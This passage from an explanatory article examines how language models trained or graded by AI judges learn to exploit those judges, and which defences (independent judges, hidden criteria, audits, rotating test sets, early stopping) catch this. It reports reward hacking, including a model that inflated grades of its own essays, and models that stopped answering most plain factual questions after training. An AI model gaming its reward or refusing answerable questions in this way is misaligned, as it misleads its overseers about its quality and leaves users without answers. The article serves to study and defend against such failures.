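| Maths, judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% accepted | 33% → 9% correct |
| Maths, judge with 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% accepted | 33% → 33% correct |
| Medicine, points added up | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 on physicians' criteria |

The maths rows are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger model gained 5.4 points in accuracy in a control run that rewarded correct answers, but it made no clear gain with any of the judges.

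Except in maths, these studies mostly use stronger models in place of people, and even the physicians' criteria were applied by a model. Direct comparisons by people are rarer, and their results are more mixed. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to write research reports and tested it on benchmarks with different judges. In a blind comparison with a rival model, people preferred its reports in 12 of 30 cases and the rival's in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts preferred the trained model's research plans about 70% of the time. A panel of three model judges agreed only moderately with those experts (a kappa of 0.30), so the experts' preferences are much better evidence than the panel's.

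Better rubrics can also produce responses that people prefer. *RAR^2* (2026) trained one model with ordinary rubrics and another with rubrics that account for how reliable the judge's verdicts are. In blind comparisons on 100 medical questions, experts preferred the second model on 72 and the first on 9. On 100 questions from a test of professional reasoning, they preferred the second on 79 and the first on 18.

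### When one judge both improves and grades a product

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote essays, graded them and revised them in response to its own comments. Its grades drifted away from those of people using the same criteria, although nobody had trained it to raise its grades. A model's bias toward its own output can widen this gap.

LinkedIn's job alerts are a harder case, because the product may have improved. The small model that selects the jobs learned from the same judge that then measured the fall in poor matches. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes the score from its own training rubric as "guaranteed to rise", and the same applies to LinkedIn's score. LinkedIn's figures usefully show that the model learned what the judge rewards, but they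 can't show how much of the improvement users would recognise.

The independent evidence is the small rise in daily users in each of the two A/B tests. Both rises were statistically significant, so the changes as a whole probably caused them. But Le and colleagues attribute the rises partly to a larger supply of good matches, which let LinkedIn send more alerts. More emails can bring people back to a site even if the jobs in them are no better. The second change cut poor matches by 51% and the first by 29%, but daily users rose by almost the same amount (0.13% and 0.12%). This comparison is weak because the effects are tiny and the second test started from a better product, but it gives no sign that users' behaviour closely follows the judge's score.

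LinkedIn could separate the explanations by keeping the number of alerts equal in both groups. It could also have experts grade results without knowing which version produced them. If the true share of poor matches fell from 10% to 7%, they would need to grade about 1,350 results from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At a minute per result, grading both sets would take 45 hours.

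### What each defence costs

A team can improve its product with a cheap judge and grade it with a better one from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a model on medical tasks. The score from the training judge, GPT-4o mini, climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The warning sign was that the scores moved in opposite directions, since a stricter judge would give lower scores anyway. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token, but the researchers used it only once every 20 steps.

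If possible, the grading judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family also detected the decline but understated it. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained against one judge also received undeserved high scores from stronger judges of other families.

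Adding the second judge to the training reward does not always help. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with the lower of two reward models' scores. Its responses beat the untrained model's in 61% of comparisons, compared with 67% for a model trained with a single reward model. A judge also stops being independent once its scores are used to choose which candidates to keep.

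**Hidden criteria.** A team can keep some criteria out of training and use them only for grading, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the physicians' criteria. Experts have to write these criteria, and engineers who study the failures in detail will start to optimise for them too. A team can also hide a different random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that hiding about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones. This requires no extra calls to the judge, but it only slowed the decline on science questions, where the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without hiding.

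People have to grade responses from the new version of a model, because a judge that agreed with them on older responses may not agree with them on new ones. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judging method that had agreed well with people on earlier stories. On stories by newer models, the method preferred those from reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them only 55% of the time.

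At ten minutes each, 100 blind comparisons take about 17 hours. They can reveal a large failure but are too few to confirm a small gain. To reliably detect the shoe shop's true lead of 1.1 points, people would have to grade about 11,000 responses from each version.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tested how often to audit. A more reliable model checked randomly chosen responses during training and penalized overrated ones. Checking 20% of responses with mild penalties raised the win rate over the untrained model to 71%. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large resulted in a 67% win rate, about the same as with no audits. The auditor was a model and other models decided the winners, so the result supports frequent checks in general but doesn't show what human audits would achieve.

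**Rotating test sets.** Testing on new requests shows whether a team has only learned to handle the old ones, and it can expose the same problem in a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that engineers tuned until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set, but it agreed only 52% of the time on the full set. A company can easily draw new requests from live traffic, but scores on different sets are not comparable, so it has to run the old version of its system on each new set too.

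The tests also have to cover the product's own task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge toward self-praise. A model trained with this judge scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while one trained with the normal judge scored 33.3. On a general chat benchmark, the model trained with the biased judge scored higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so a team that checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

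**Fewer candidates and shorter training.** If the shop compares 20 prompts instead of 100, it gives up about 0.4 points of true improvement, but the winner's score overstates its lead by 2.2 points instead of 2.9. It could also use the judge to narrow 100 prompts to the top five, then choose among those by human review or an A/B test.

In training, the equivalent is to stop early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was not useful for deciding when to stop because it kept rising almost to the end.

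### When an imperfect score is good enough

The shop's winning prompt is still better than a typical prompt, but its measured lead is three times its true lead. The inflated estimate does little harm if the shop only needs to choose a prompt. It matters more if the new prompt costs extra to run, or if the shop skips an A/B test because the lead looks large.

Light optimisation can also produce gains that other judges confirm. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), one Llama model guided the choice of prompts and scored the results. Judges from other model families then rescored the answers from ten of these prompts and ten prompts from a competing method. The paper's method kept its advantage with every judge.

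Training against an imperfect judge can work too. Chang and colleagues used their distilled judge, which agrees with people about 80% of the time, to train three models to write instructions. Scores rose by more than 10 points, and performance on 12 standard tests did not systematically fall. The tests are evidence against broad damage, but the size of the gain is unconfirmed because the same judge gave both the rewards and the final scores.

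Longer optimisation does not always make the average response worse. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, 41–66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality, but quality levelled off instead of collapsing. They credit a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour. A steady average can still hide serious faults. After training with one of the reward models, two groups of models left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A company would quickly notice this by reading some responses or asking the model a few questions with known answers.
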